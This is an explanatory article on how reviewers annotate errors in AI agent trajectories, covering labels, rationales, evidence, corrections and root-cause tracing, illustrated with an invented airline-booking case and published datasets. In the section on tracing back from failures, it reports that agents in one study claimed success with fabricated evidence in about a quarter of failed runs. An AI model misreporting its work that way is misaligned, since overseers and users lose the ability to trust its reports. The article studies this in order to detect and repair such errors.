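# Rationales and corrective actions in the annotation of AI agent errors

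## What a label, a rationale and a corrective action each record

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, operates a computer or talks to a user, reads what comes back and decides what to do next. The full record of one run is called a trajectory. It includes what the agent observed, the actions it took, the results its tools returned and any reasoning it wrote down. A step is one action together with what the agent saw before it and what followed. Trajectories can be long. The failed customer-service runs in *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had a median length of 36 steps, and annotators spent about 20 minutes on each.

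People who review a trajectory can leave three kinds of annotation on it. An error label marks a step, or the whole run, as wrong, with or without a category such as "policy violation". A rationale explains in free text why the step is wrong. A good rationale also cites evidence from the trajectory, such as a passage, screenshot or tool result. A corrective action, or correction for short, states what the agent should have done at that step. Datasets differ in which of these they collect. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects all of them for failed runs of agents that operate desktop software.

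### An invented example

The following case is invented, but its setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that uses simulated customers, booking tools and a written company policy.

This morning a customer bought a basic economy ticket for a Friday flight. She now asks the airline's support agent to move her to Saturday. The agent has the airline's policy in its instructions, and three points in it matter here. Customers cannot change a basic economy flight, even after paying for a cabin upgrade. Within 24 hours of purchase they may cancel any booking for a full refund and then book again at the current price. The tool that changes flights does not check the fare, so the agent has to. The run goes like this:

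1. The agent asks for the booking reference, and the customer gives it.
2. The agent looks up the booking. The tool result lists the fare as basic economy and shows that she bought the ticket this morning.
3. The agent writes in its reasoning, "Basic economy, bought less than 24 hours ago, so she can change it." It tells her that the change is possible and asks her to confirm. She does.
4. The agent calls the change tool, which moves her to the Saturday flight.
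5. The agent tells her that she is all set.

An annotator might record the following.

| Annotation | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error label | Policy violation, step 3 |
| Rationale | The agent promised a change that the policy rules out for this fare. It read the fare correctly but took the 24-hour rule, which covers cancellation only, for a rule about changes. |
| Evidence | The fare in the tool result of step 2; the agent's reasoning in step 3; the policy's rules on basic economy and on cancellation |
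| Correction | At step 3, tell the customer that she cannot change a basic economy flight. Offer to cancel the booking for a full refund and to book the Saturday flight at the current price. |

The label is on step 3, although the booking changes only at step 4. At step 4 the agent carries out a promise it had already made, so step 3 is the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduces the mistake that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators work this way, tracing back from the visible failure and skipping any step that only continued an earlier mistake.

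If the customer had changed her mind at step 3 and kept her Friday flight, the booking would be correct, but the promise would still have been wrong. Such a run could well pass the test used by Yao and colleagues, who compare the final database with a goal state and check that the agent's replies contain certain required information. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) treats correctness as local to the step because a run can contain an error and still succeed. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "error" for a problem at a step and "failure" for how the run ends.

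### One label, several causes

Without the line of reasoning in step 3, the label would still be correct, but a reader could not tell what went wrong inside the step. At least two explanations would fit the record equally well. The agent may have overlooked the fare in the tool result, or it may have read the fare and misapplied the rule.

A developer would repair these errors differently. If the agent overlooks fares, the developer could move the fare to the top of the tool result or make the agent restate it before answering any question about changes. Neither repair would have helped in the original run, where the agent's reasoning included the words "basic economy" and the agent still went wrong. In that case, the developer would need to make the policy's distinction between cancelling and changing clearer, or train the agent on examples that apply the rule correctly. A developer who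 has only a count of policy violations would have to reread the runs to choose between these repairs.

One fix that does not depend on the cause is to make the change tool reject basic economy bookings, so that step 4 fails. An airline that can add such a check should probably do so before it pays anyone to write rationales. But the check would come too late to prevent the promise at step 3, and similar checks may not be available for every rule. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared an airline policy with a retail policy and found 32 validation checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools, although the airline rules were more complicated. Cao hypothesizes that complex rules are harder to turn into tool checks, but two domains are too few to separate complexity from enforcement.

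Both causes occur in practice. Barke and colleagues classified 39 failed retail runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by the error from which each run never recovered. In eight runs (20.5%) the agent misread a tool's output, and in another eight it failed to follow instructions or the plan. The sample is small and the model is old, so current agents may not show the same even split. Coding agents present a similar difficulty. Zhao and colleagues observe that the same visible error can have very different causes, so in 1,184 failed command-line runs they annotated what triggered the decisive error instead of its symptom.

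Sometimes the fault lies outside the agent. In the airline policy of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to the test by Yao and colleagues, basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin. Cao found that the policy doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Two of the benchmark's tasks depend on the answer. Three models attempted each task four times, succeeding in 1 of 12 attempts on one task and 6 of 12 on the other. When the maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed the workaround in one and refused it in the other, but left the policy text unchanged. An annotator who labels such a run "policy violation" blames the agent for a defect in the policy, and the useful repair is to add a clarifying sentence to the policy. The invented airline's policy has that sentence, which is why its rule mentions cabin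 upgrades. It also explicitly permits customers to cancel and rebook, which closes another gap that Cao found in the *τ²-Bench* policy.

Better categories could capture some of what a written rationale records. *AgentAtlas* (2026) replaces the single failure label with two independent fields, one for the kind of mistake and one for its impact. The first has separate values for "missed constraint" and "misread observation". Zhang and colleagues separate perception errors, where the agent misunderstands what is on the screen, from errors of task reasoning and control, where it picks or keeps the wrong plan. Either scheme would distinguish an overlooked fare from a misapplied rule, and categories are much easier than paragraphs to count across thousands of runs.

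But categories are coarse. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 110 of 204 failures fell under task reasoning and control, which includes broken constraints, missing subgoals, memory loss and failed self-correction. Subtypes are narrower, but a list drawn up in advance is unlikely to include "took the 24-hour cancellation rule for a rule about changes". A developer needs that detail to rewrite the policy.

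A compulsory cause field also invites guessing. With the reasoning line deleted, an annotator does not know whether the agent overlooked the fare, and free text lets her say she is unsure. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) classifies failures by cause to see which remedies help with which. It counts a cause as evidence-backed when a logged event or an evaluator's record establishes it. Where that evidence does not settle the category, a language model supplies a hypothesis, which stays marked as one. This precaution was warranted, because for one benchmark an independent judge did not reproduce the model's 305 labels, and the analyses by cause leave them out. The paper's cause labels come from programs and models, so they do not measure how well people would do the same task.

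The correction records what the agent should have done next, which neither the label nor the rationale contains. They explain that the agent must not promise the change, and why, but the agent could then refuse and stop there, hand the customer to a human colleague, or refuse and offer to cancel and rebook. Only the last gets her onto the Saturday flight. Yao and colleagues illustrate their airline tasks with this situation, in which the agent has to refuse a change to a basic economy flight and then propose cancelling and rebooking. The correction cannot replace the rationale, because it would be the same whether the agent had overlooked the fare or misapplied the rule.

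### What the annotations are for

The most direct use of rationales and corrective actions is to repair the agent. A developer who reads in five rationales that the agent confuses cancelling with changing can rewrite the policy right away. She can also add the diagnosis and the correction to the agent's prompt and rerun the agent from just before the error, as Zhang and colleagues did with failed desktop runs.

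Annotations also help reviewers audit the labels. If a label says only "policy violation, step 3", a second reader has to go through the run again to check it. With a rationale that cites the fare and the cancellation rule, she can check a few lines of text instead, and reject the label if the policy permits the change.

Training uses the most data. An agent can learn from a correction as an example of the right action, much as in older work on imitation, where an expert corrects a learner's own actions. Developers can use rationales to train a reward model, which scores outputs or actions, and then use those scores to train or select other models.

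The remaining use is to test evaluators, which are programs, usually themselves language models, that judge trajectories or find errors in them. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had people with experience in software engineering and log debugging annotate 841 errors in 148 trajectories, then measured how often language models named the same category at the same location. This kind of comparison can miss that a judgement is right by accident. For example, an evaluator might flag step 3 of the airline run as a policy violation on the grounds that the agent never looked up the booking. The category and step match the human label, but the explanation is false. A human rationale gives the tester something to compare that explanation with.

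### Where the practice comes from

Researchers asked annotators for their reasons before language-model agents existed, but the early studies concern short texts with one label per document and no action to correct. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a classifier to sort 2,000 movie reviews into positive and negative. Their "rationales" were highlighted passages, which correspond to what agent annotation treats as evidence. One of the authors highlighted between eight and nine passages per review in 1,800 reviews. For each passage, the team made a copy of the review with that passage deleted and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. For a positive review x, a copy v and classifier weights w, the added condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ sets how large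 the drop in confidence should be. The method penalizes violations of this condition rather than forbidding them. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of those reviews gave 91.7%. In a separate timing study, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of four annotators and more than quadrupled it for the other. That study also showed that a highlight records which passage an annotator marked, but not how she interpreted it, which requires a written explanation. In four cases, one annotator had marked a passage as grounds for a positive verdict and another had marked part of the same passage as grounds for a negative one. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws".

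McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, applied the idea to paid crowd workers who judged whether a web page was relevant to a search query. Some workers gave only a judgement, while others also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. On 700 pages, the accuracy of a single judgement against expert labels was 65% without the excerpt and 80% with it. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This analysis ignored the excerpts themselves, so the gain came from requiring workers to supply them. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, but they were only about 8% of the total, and newcomers took longer to reach a steady pace when they had to supply an excerpt. In a further experiment, a second worker saw the first worker's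 judgement and excerpt, could change the judgement, and had to explain in free text why she agreed or disagreed. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. For example, one first worker had marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" for someone who wanted to adopt a dog, but had pasted in a passage about rescue dogs in need of a new home. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the label to "Definitely Relevant".

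## Choosing the fields of the annotation record

McDonnell and colleagues got better judgements from crowd workers by adding one field to a form. A form for agent errors could have a dozen fields, each of which takes time to fill in. Existing datasets use quite different selections of these fields.

Two of these datasets, TRAIL and CUAErrorBench, come from work already described. Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL from agents that research questions on the web or fix software bugs. Zhang and colleagues' CUAErrorBench contains failed desktop runs. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected RootSE, a set of failed runs of coding agents. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the step that led to plausible but wrong answers.

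Two more datasets offer a contrast, because people wrote little or none of the explanation in them. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) marks errors in long web-research runs and publishes a subset as TELBench. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) labels desktop runs to test reward models. Like the other desktop dataset, it uses tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary office and system software.

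| Dataset | Runs | Size | Annotation fields | Who wrote the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues | Web research and bug fixing; all but four runs contain errors | 148 runs, 841 errors | Location, category, evidence, description and impact of each error; four scores for the whole run | People |
| CUAErrorBench, Zhang and colleagues | Failed desktop runs of three models | 204 runs | Root-cause step, category, evidence, correction, confidence | People, who could see a model's proposal |
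| RootSE, Wang, Xie and Huo | Failed runs of four coding agents | 102 runs | Earliest decisive step, justification | People |
| AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues | Seven agent frameworks; 443 runs with wrong answers, 250 with right ones | 693 runs | Verdict on the run, category, responsible step, causal explanation | People, who checked drafts by models |
| TELBench, Wang, Feng and colleagues | Web research with two frameworks and three models | 2,790 annotated runs, 1,000 of them in the benchmark | Error or no error for every span, main fault, rationale | Models; experts could edit the text |
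| CUARewardBench, Youtu-Agent Team | Desktop runs of seven agent models, about half of them successful | 272 runs, 346 steps | Success of the run, correctness of selected steps | Nobody; the annotations are labels |

A span in TELBench is a stretch of a run with one local goal, such as checking a source. Only CUAErrorBench has a field for the correction. The last column matters for studying how people explain errors, because the explanations in AgentHallu and TELBench are at best a mixture of human and machine writing.

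### Every error or only the root cause

Deshpande and colleagues marked every error they found, 5.7 per run on average. In CUAErrorBench, RootSE and AgentHallu, each failed run has one marked step.

Wang, Xie and Huo define that step as the earliest decisive one. A step in a failed run is decisive if some alternative to it would have made the run succeed, with all earlier steps unchanged. In the invented airline run, steps 3 and 4 are both decisive, since the agent could still have withdrawn its promise before calling the change tool, so the label goes on step 3.

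Taken literally, the definition would push the label back even further. If the agent had recited the rules for every fare at step 1, it might well have avoided the mistake, but there was nothing wrong with that step. Guidelines should therefore also require that the labeled step be an error. Wang, Xie and Huo tell annotators to mark a step only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several hypotheses. Liu and colleagues build the requirement into the definition by asking what would happen if the agent had taken the step's "correct counterpart".

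A single root cause gives a developer one place to intervene and one point from which to restart the agent, but some failures have more than one cause. Wang, Xie and Huo kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because several failed tests may reflect several unrelated mistakes. This rule removed 262 of the 364 runs that had passed their earlier filters. A team that annotates its own failures can't be so selective, and should expect some runs to need a form with room for more than one cause.

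Marking every error shows how often each kind occurs and catches rare failures of tools and services, which Deshpande and colleagues consider critical because agents often cannot recover from them. It also produces many small entries. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors in TRAIL. Repeated errors also need a counting rule. Deshpande and colleagues instruct the language models they test to report the first instance of an error, except for excessive tool calls, where they should report the last.

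Another rule has to cover the consequences of an error. Wang, Feng and colleagues mark any span that introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalizes a mistaken judgement. By that standard, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the airline run are all errors, although the agent misread the policy only once. Without a link between the three entries, a reader would count three separate mistakes.

A sensible compromise is to write a full record for the root cause and a label with one line of text for every other independent error. Annotators can list steps that only carry an earlier error forward under that error. If a run has two independent root causes, each gets a full record.

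### Failed runs, successful runs or both

CUAErrorBench and RootSE contain only failed runs because they annotate root causes of failure. Their data can show what to repair, but not how often an evaluator raises a false alarm, so a program that reports an error in every run would appear to raise none.

Wang, Feng and colleagues found at least one error in 36.9% of successful runs, which is a problem for datasets that label runs as error-free based on the final answer. Liu and colleagues count a run as hallucinated exactly when its answer is wrong, so their 250 clean runs may include some in which the agent made a mistake but still answered correctly. These runs can still be used to test whether an evaluator recognizes a correct answer.

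To mark errors inside successful runs, annotators need a standard that doesn't depend on the run's outcome. One option is a written rule, such as the airline's policy. The Youtu-Agent Team instead counts a step as correct if it raises the probability of success and incorrect if it lowers it. Annotators can only estimate this probability. Steps that don't change it are redundant, and the team largely left these out because they do less harm and are hard to identify reliably. Using this standard, the team marked bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones.

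CUARewardBench also labels only key steps, meaning good ones that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. An unlabelled step may therefore be right, wrong or redundant. TELBench labels every span, so somebody has judged any span without an error to be fine. A new dataset should include an explicit entry for "reviewed, no error found". Otherwise nobody can tell a run without errors from one that the annotator did not finish reviewing.

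Annotating successful runs yields fewer errors per hour because an annotator often reads a whole run and finds none. A sample is enough to estimate how often these runs contain errors, but it should be random because selection distorts the frequencies. Liu and colleagues, for instance, dropped every run on which four language models fully agreed. This made the test harder, but it also means that the shares of their categories describe difficult cases rather than agent errors in general.

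### Free text and quoted evidence

In RootSE the justification is free text. In the annotation guideline's sample justification, the agent misread a bug report at step 1 as a request for a new function, so the whole implementation had the wrong aim. This is a good rationale and quick to write, but it takes longer to check. RootSE runs average about 50 steps and nearly 300,000 characters, and a single step can contain pages of program code, so a reader who knows the step number still has to find the sentence in which the misreading occurs.

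Deshpande and colleagues record the evidence for an error separately from its description. In one of their records, the evidence is a line of code that prints a tool's full output, and the description explains that the agent's instructions forbid printing more than 500 characters. A program can check whether the quoted line occurs at the stated location, which no program can do for a paraphrase. One quotation is often not enough, however. This line of code looks harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the 500-character limit, which is in the instructions and not in the step. An evidence field should therefore accept several passages, each with its own location, so that the annotator can cite both the action and the rule it broke.

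Zhang and colleagues have no separate field for the rationale and record it in the evidence field. In one of their cases, a spreadsheet task called for a line chart. According to the entry for step 21, the agent believed the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected, while the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. A single field works well when the error is a mismatch that anyone can see, but less well for the airline case, where all the quotations could be accurate and the annotator's reading of the policy could still be wrong. With separate fields, a reviewer can accept the evidence and reject the inference.

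When an error is an omission, the annotator has no passage to quote. If an agent never checks the fare, for example, she can cite the rule that required the check and the range of steps she searched for it. For screenshots, the equivalent of a quotation is the step number and a box around the relevant part of the screen.

### The form of the correction

When a record has no field for the correction, the explanation is usually the only place annotators can put it. Deshpande and colleagues give the models they test a sample record about an agent that stated the wind speed in Paris without looking it up. Its description field ends with the advice that the system should have used the search tool. Anyone who wants to train an agent on such advice first has to separate it from the diagnosis.

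Zhang and colleagues define the correction in their record format as a "concrete action or strategy", without specifying what form it should take. In the chart case, the correction is to select "Points and Lines" before continuing. A person could do that immediately, but a program would still need the button's position.

An executable action, such as a complete tool call or the exact text of a message, is the easiest form of correction to replay and train on. It is also the narrowest, because it records one action when several others might have been just as good. One wrong argument in a tool call makes the whole entry useless. A strategy such as "offer to cancel and rebook" covers all the acceptable wordings, but a person or a system has to turn it into an action, and a vague strategy such as "be more careful with the policy" gives no guidance.

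An edit lies between these, with the annotator changing only the faulty part of the agent's own output. Wang, Xie and Huo did this for 30 randomly chosen runs, replacing flawed reasoning with a corrected diagnosis or plan, or a faulty code change with a corrected one, and the agent then completed all 30 tasks. This is good evidence that both kinds of edit can work, but it doesn't show which works better, and they report no comparison with agents that resumed from the same point without an edit. An edit also needs something to correct, so it suits written plans and code better than mouse clicks.

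For most datasets, it is best to require a strategy of one or two sentences and make an executable action optional. The strategy records what the annotator considers essential, and the action is one way of carrying it out. In the airline case, the action at step 3 is a message. It cannot call the cancellation tool because the customer has not yet agreed to give up her ticket.

### Severity and confidence

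Deshpande and colleagues rate the impact of each error as low, medium or high. In the largest group of errors, which includes formatting mistakes, they rate about 44% as low. A developer who prioritized errors by frequency alone would start with that group and spend much of her time on low-impact errors.

The TELBench corpus is further evidence that frequency is a poor guide to severity. Gaps in evidence are its most common fault, but runs that contain one fail less often than runs with certain rarer faults, such as a missed check. These are associations, and missed checks may just be more common on hard tasks. Still, with 2,790 runs and their outcomes, Wang, Feng and colleagues could estimate which faults are associated with failure without asking annotators to rate severity. A team with a hundred runs has too few for such an estimate and needs annotators to judge severity.

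A severity field is most useful when annotators mark every error or review successful runs. If they record only the root causes of failed runs, every error was serious enough to make its run fail, so the rating can only separate failures by how much harm they did. In either case, the severity levels need clear definitions. The Youtu-Agent Team makes a usable distinction between unintended changes that somebody has to undo and harmless extra actions, such as a stray click on the desktop.

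Annotators can express doubt in the confidence field. Zhang and colleagues base confidence on whether competing explanations remain plausible. Their automatic debugger uses a numerical scale on which 0.9 and above means a single clear root cause, 0.5 to 0.69 means several plausible candidates, and anything lower means weak evidence. Human annotators probably don't need such fine steps, and "high", "medium" and "low" would be enough.

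A single confidence rating hides what the annotator is unsure about. If the airline run had lacked the line of reasoning, the annotator would have been sure of the step but not of the cause, and one medium rating would have made her look unsure of both. Rating the step and the cause separately avoids this with little extra work. When the annotator is sure only of the step, a trainer could then use the label and the correction and leave out the rationale.

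### Faults outside the agent

Some runs fail although the agent did nothing wrong. In CUAErrorBench, 13 of the 204 failures are coded as having external causes. Ten of these come from ambiguous or incorrect task descriptions, reference answers or metrics. Another 20 runs are coded "infeasible task", which is easy to mistake for an external cause. The benchmark's designers deliberately made these tasks impossible, and the agent's error was to attempt them instead of reporting that they could not be done.

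Before annotation began, Wang, Xie and Huo removed 136 of 500 candidate runs (27%) because the tasks were defective. In 88 of them the task description was ambiguous, and in the other 48 the tests checked requirements that were not in the task description. Removing such runs makes a benchmark cleaner, but a company that reviews its own agent should keep them, because they show which tasks and tests it has to repair.

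Annotation schemes usually put external faults in the same list as the agent's mistakes. Deshpande and colleagues have categories for rate limits, failed logins and timeouts, and Liu and colleagues have one for incorrect messages from the user. A shared list is simple, but it makes annotators choose between an external fault and an agent mistake when both contributed, such as when a search tool returns an error message and the agent then invents a search result. Wang, Feng and colleagues deal with this by not treating tool noise as an error in itself. In this example, the invented result would count as an error but the failed search would not, so the record would omit the tool's defect.

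A separate field for the source of the fault avoids the choice. Its values could be the agent, a tool or the environment, the task or policy text, the test, and the user, and annotators should be able to tick more than one. If the airline's policy had said nothing about changing a flight after a cabin upgrade, as in the policy that Cao examined, an annotator could tick "task or policy text" for a run whose outcome depended on that question.

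### A complete record and a minimal one

The record below extends the short one given earlier for the airline run. For each field, the right-hand column gives a question that nobody could answer reliably without it.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the run | Failed. The agent changed the flight; the policy allowed only cancelling and rebooking. | How often do errors occur in runs that succeed? |
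| Step | 3, root cause | Where should a developer intervene or restart the agent? |
| Steps that carry the error forward | 4 and 5 | Are the later mistakes new or only consequences? |
| Source of the fault | Agent | Does the repair belong in the agent, or in the tools, the policy or the test? |
| Category | Policy violation | How common is this kind of error across all runs? |
| Rationale | The agent read the fare correctly but applied the 24-hour rule for cancellations to a change of flight. | What went wrong inside the step? |
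| Evidence | Step 2, tool result: basic economy fare, bought this morning. Step 3, reasoning: "so she can change it". Policy: the rules on basic economy and on cancellation. | Can a second reader confirm the rationale without rereading the run? |
| Correction, strategy | Refuse the change. Offer to cancel for a full refund and book Saturday at the current price. | What should the agent have done? |
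| Correction, action | Send: "I can't change a basic economy ticket, but I can cancel it for a full refund and book Saturday at today's price. Would you like that?" | Exactly which output could a program replay or train on? |
| Severity | High. The agent altered a booking against the policy, and someone may have to undo it. | Which errors should the developer repair first? |
| Confidence | Step: high. Cause: high, because the agent wrote down its reasoning. | Which records need a second annotator? |
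| Notes | The change tool does not check the fare. | What did the designers of the form fail to foresee? |

With a small budget, three fields are enough for failed runs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | 3 |
| Source of the fault | Agent |
| What went wrong, and what instead | The agent promised to change a "basic economy" ticket (fare in step 2). It took the 24-hour cancellation rule for a rule about changes. It should have refused and offered to cancel and rebook. |

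The guidelines should require the text field to contain a quotation with its location, a reason and an alternative. The category can be added later by sorting the explanations, but nobody can recover an explanation from a category. Wang, Feng and colleagues derived their 18 faults by sorting rationales in this way, though models had written those rationales.

The shorter form saves less time than its length suggests. Deshpande and colleagues report that annotating a run takes 30 to 40 minutes, or about two hours including four rounds of review. Much of that time probably goes into reading the run, which takes equally long with any form. A team that needs to save more time should annotate fewer runs before it drops the explanation.

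## Finding the error and writing the rationale

Where an annotator starts reading matters if reading the run takes up most of her time. An annotator who starts at step 1 will notice several odd-looking steps without knowing which of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues therefore have annotators of desktop runs start at the end, where the failure is visible, and work backward. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for coding agents.

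### Tracing back from the failure

Taken together, the two sets of instructions give roughly this procedure:

1. Confirm the failure. Compare what the run left behind with what the task asked for, and check that the task and the test were sound.
2. Trace backward. Find the step that produced the visible symptom, ask which earlier decision led to that step, and repeat.
3. At each step, decide whether the agent made a new mistake there or only carried an earlier one forward.
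4. Stop at the earliest new mistake that led to the failure. This is the root-cause step.
5. Cite the passages or screenshots that show the mistake.
6. Write the reason.

The agent's closing message does not help with the first item. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed command-line runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fabricated evidence. Annotators also need to check failed tests, because some tests are defective. Li and colleagues give annotators the reference solution and access to the execution environment so that they can settle doubtful cases by hand.

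Annotators have to trace backward because the symptom often appears many steps after the cause. In half of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' data, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first outward sign typically appeared around step 16. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a repository managed by git, a tool that records changes to files. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository's folder and move into it. The command printed nothing, as it also would after a successful move, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the agent tried to register the finished files and git reported that there was no repository.

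An annotator can tell a new mistake from an inherited one by asking whether the step would still be wrong if everything before it had been as the agent assumed. The command at step 23 would have been fine inside the repository, as would the steps that wrote the pages, so the label does not belong on step 23. Step 2 would still be wrong, because the agent had no earlier mistake to inherit and did not check where it was.

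*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cascade error" for an answer that is correct in itself but builds on a wrong intermediate result. The study examined agents in long data-analysis sessions. A model classified their wrong answers, and people audited the classification. Cascade errors were the largest of three groups that together made up 52% to 69% of the failures, depending on the agent's model. An annotator who treated every wrong answer as a new mistake would therefore badly overcount the agent's mistakes.

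A step can also inherit one mistake and add another. If git had printed a warning at step 6 and the agent had ignored it, the agent would have made a new error, although the root cause would still be at step 2.

Li and colleagues stop tracing when the preceding steps contain no error or when the cause of the failure, such as a network timeout during installation, is unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. They count a step that fails for such an outside cause as the agent's mistake only if the agent chose an avoidable path, which annotators check by entering the execution environment.

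### When a wrong idea becomes an error

Agents try things out, and many of their ideas are wrong. The published guidelines treat these ideas differently.

| | CUAErrorBench | CodeTracer | RootSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the search starts | The visible failure | The failing test output | No fixed direction |
| Where it stops | The earliest step that adds a new causal error | The earliest decision that set off the chain of errors | The earliest step whose replacement could have saved the run |
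| Wrong hypotheses | No separate rule | "Incorrect hypotheses" is one of six error types | An error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction |
| Doubtful steps | Lower confidence rating | Count as incorrect, with a note | No separate rule |
| Text that annotators write | Evidence and correction | A note on ambiguous steps | Why this step is the earliest decisive error and how it led to the failure |

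The RootSE rule from Wang, Xie and Huo is sensible, because an agent that looks for a bug in three files and finds it in the third has done nothing wrong in the first two. Wang, Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to web research. In their annotations, failed searches, tentative hypotheses and mistakes the agent recovers from are not errors by themselves. Only 2.9% of the spans where agents retrieved information carry an error label, compared with 60.5% of the spans where they decided between candidates. The rule explains part of this gap, since a search for the wrong candidate does not count as an error until the agent relies on the result.

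The word "settled" is hard to apply. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create a shared folder. It used sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is missing. At step 2 the agent wrote, "It seems I don't have sudo privileges", and tried again without sudo. At step 3 it declared that it lacked permission and moved to a different folder. Zhao and colleagues treat the false assumption at step 2 as the decisive error, but under the RootSE rule an annotator could argue that step 2 was still exploration.

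A workable criterion is to label the first action that makes sense only if the idea is true. Here that is the move to another folder at step 3. In the airline run, the agent told the customer that the change was possible, which makes sense only if the 24-hour rule applies. It would have been exploring if it had written, "The 24-hour rule may allow a change, so I'll check the policy."

Some rules for coding agents don't work for agents that talk to people. Li and colleagues instruct a language model to label an action "incorrect" only if it changes the state of the system; an exploratory step can at worst be "unuseful". Applying this rule literally to the airline run would move the label from the promise at step 3 to the tool call at step 4, because the promise doesn't change the database. Guidelines for agents that talk to people should count a commitment to the user as an action.

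The rule for doubtful steps also depends on how a team will use the data. Li and colleagues label these steps "incorrect" by default, which catches more mistakes but also marks some acceptable steps as wrong. A team training an agent on the labels would do better to keep doubtful steps separate so it can leave them out.

### What a usable rationale contains

Once the annotator has found the step where the agent made the error, she has to explain to someone who has not read the run which requirement the agent broke, which observation shows it, and how the mistake led to the failure.

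The requirement is easy to leave out because the annotator has just read it, but an experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests how much it matters. A model read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the agent could still recover. It caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement when given only the task's name, and 22% when also given the core requirements. For failures caused by the environment, the figure rose only from 38% to 42%. These results come from a model reading unfinished runs, so they don't measure what people can do. But they fit the airline case, where a friendly promise to move a flight looks like good service to anyone who hasn't read the policy.

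The observation often precedes the faulty step. Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as "epistemic", meaning the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A rationale for such an error has to cite the place where the information appeared, which in the airline run is the tool result of step 2.

Annotators should cite only what the agent could have known. Someone with the reference solution open can easily fault an agent for missing a fact it had no way to see. One of Li and colleagues' prompts for models defines an incorrect action as one that is wrong given the evidence available at that time. Human annotators need the same standard. If the booking tool had wrongly listed the ticket as a flexible fare, the promise would have been reasonable and the fault would lie with the tool.

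Explaining how the error led to the failure lets a reader challenge the choice of step. In Zhang and colleagues' chart example, the annotators noted that the agent misread the chart type, continued through the chart dialog, and produced points without connecting lines. A reader can then ask whether a later step could have prevented the failure. Without this explanation, the annotator may have found a real mistake that had no effect on the outcome.

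The following three rationales could all accompany the label "policy violation, step 3".

| | Rationale | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The agent misunderstood the airline's policy. | True, but it names neither the rule nor the fare. The same sentence would fit almost any policy violation. |
| Circular | The agent should not have promised the change, because doing so violated the policy. | It repeats the label in a full sentence. |
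| Good | The policy rules out changes to basic economy flights, and the tool result in step 2 lists that fare. The agent's reasoning in step 3 gives the purchase "less than 24 hours ago" as grounds for a change, but the 24-hour rule covers cancellation only. The agent promised the change and carried it out in step 4. | A reader can check each claim against the run or the policy. |

Reviewers can quickly check for weak and circular rationales. A rationale is too weak if it could be pasted under a different run with the same label. It is circular if a reader who already knows the label learns nothing from it. A good rationale is longer, but an annotator who has traced the error already has the information to write it.

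### The agent's reasoning is evidence, not proof

The good rationale describes the grounds stated in "the agent's reasoning" rather than what the agent believed. This wording is deliberate, because written reasoning can mislead an annotator in two ways.

First, the agent's reasoning can be wrong about the world, as in the chart example, so the annotator should compare each factual claim in it with the tool result or screenshot before repeating the claim. Zhang and colleagues list mismatches between reasoning and screen among the kinds of evidence an annotator can cite.

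Second, the reasoning may not be what produced the action. Zhang and colleagues assigned 9 of 204 failures to a category for actions that do not match the agent's stated plan. Even when the two match, that does not prove the reasoning caused the action. The airline agent might have promised the change because the customer asked for it, and the sentence about 24 hours might have made no difference. Nobody can rule this out by reading one run. If the same confusion appears in ten runs, it becomes a more plausible cause. A stronger test is to clarify the rule in the policy, run the agent again and see whether the promise disappears.

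High confidence in the cause is still reasonable for this run. The explanation fits the record, but nobody has tested it.

Reasoning written before an action deserves more weight than an explanation the agent gives after things have gone wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable.

### Who annotates, and how long it takes

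Most published datasets rely on a few specialists. RootSE had two annotators with three years of experience in software development who had used coding agents before. A third person with extensive experience building such agents settled their disagreements. All three drafted criteria separately, then agreed on a common guideline. Li and colleagues annotated their runs themselves. Zhang and colleagues had six members of their research team do the annotation, after briefing them on the error categories and on the difference between a symptom and its cause.

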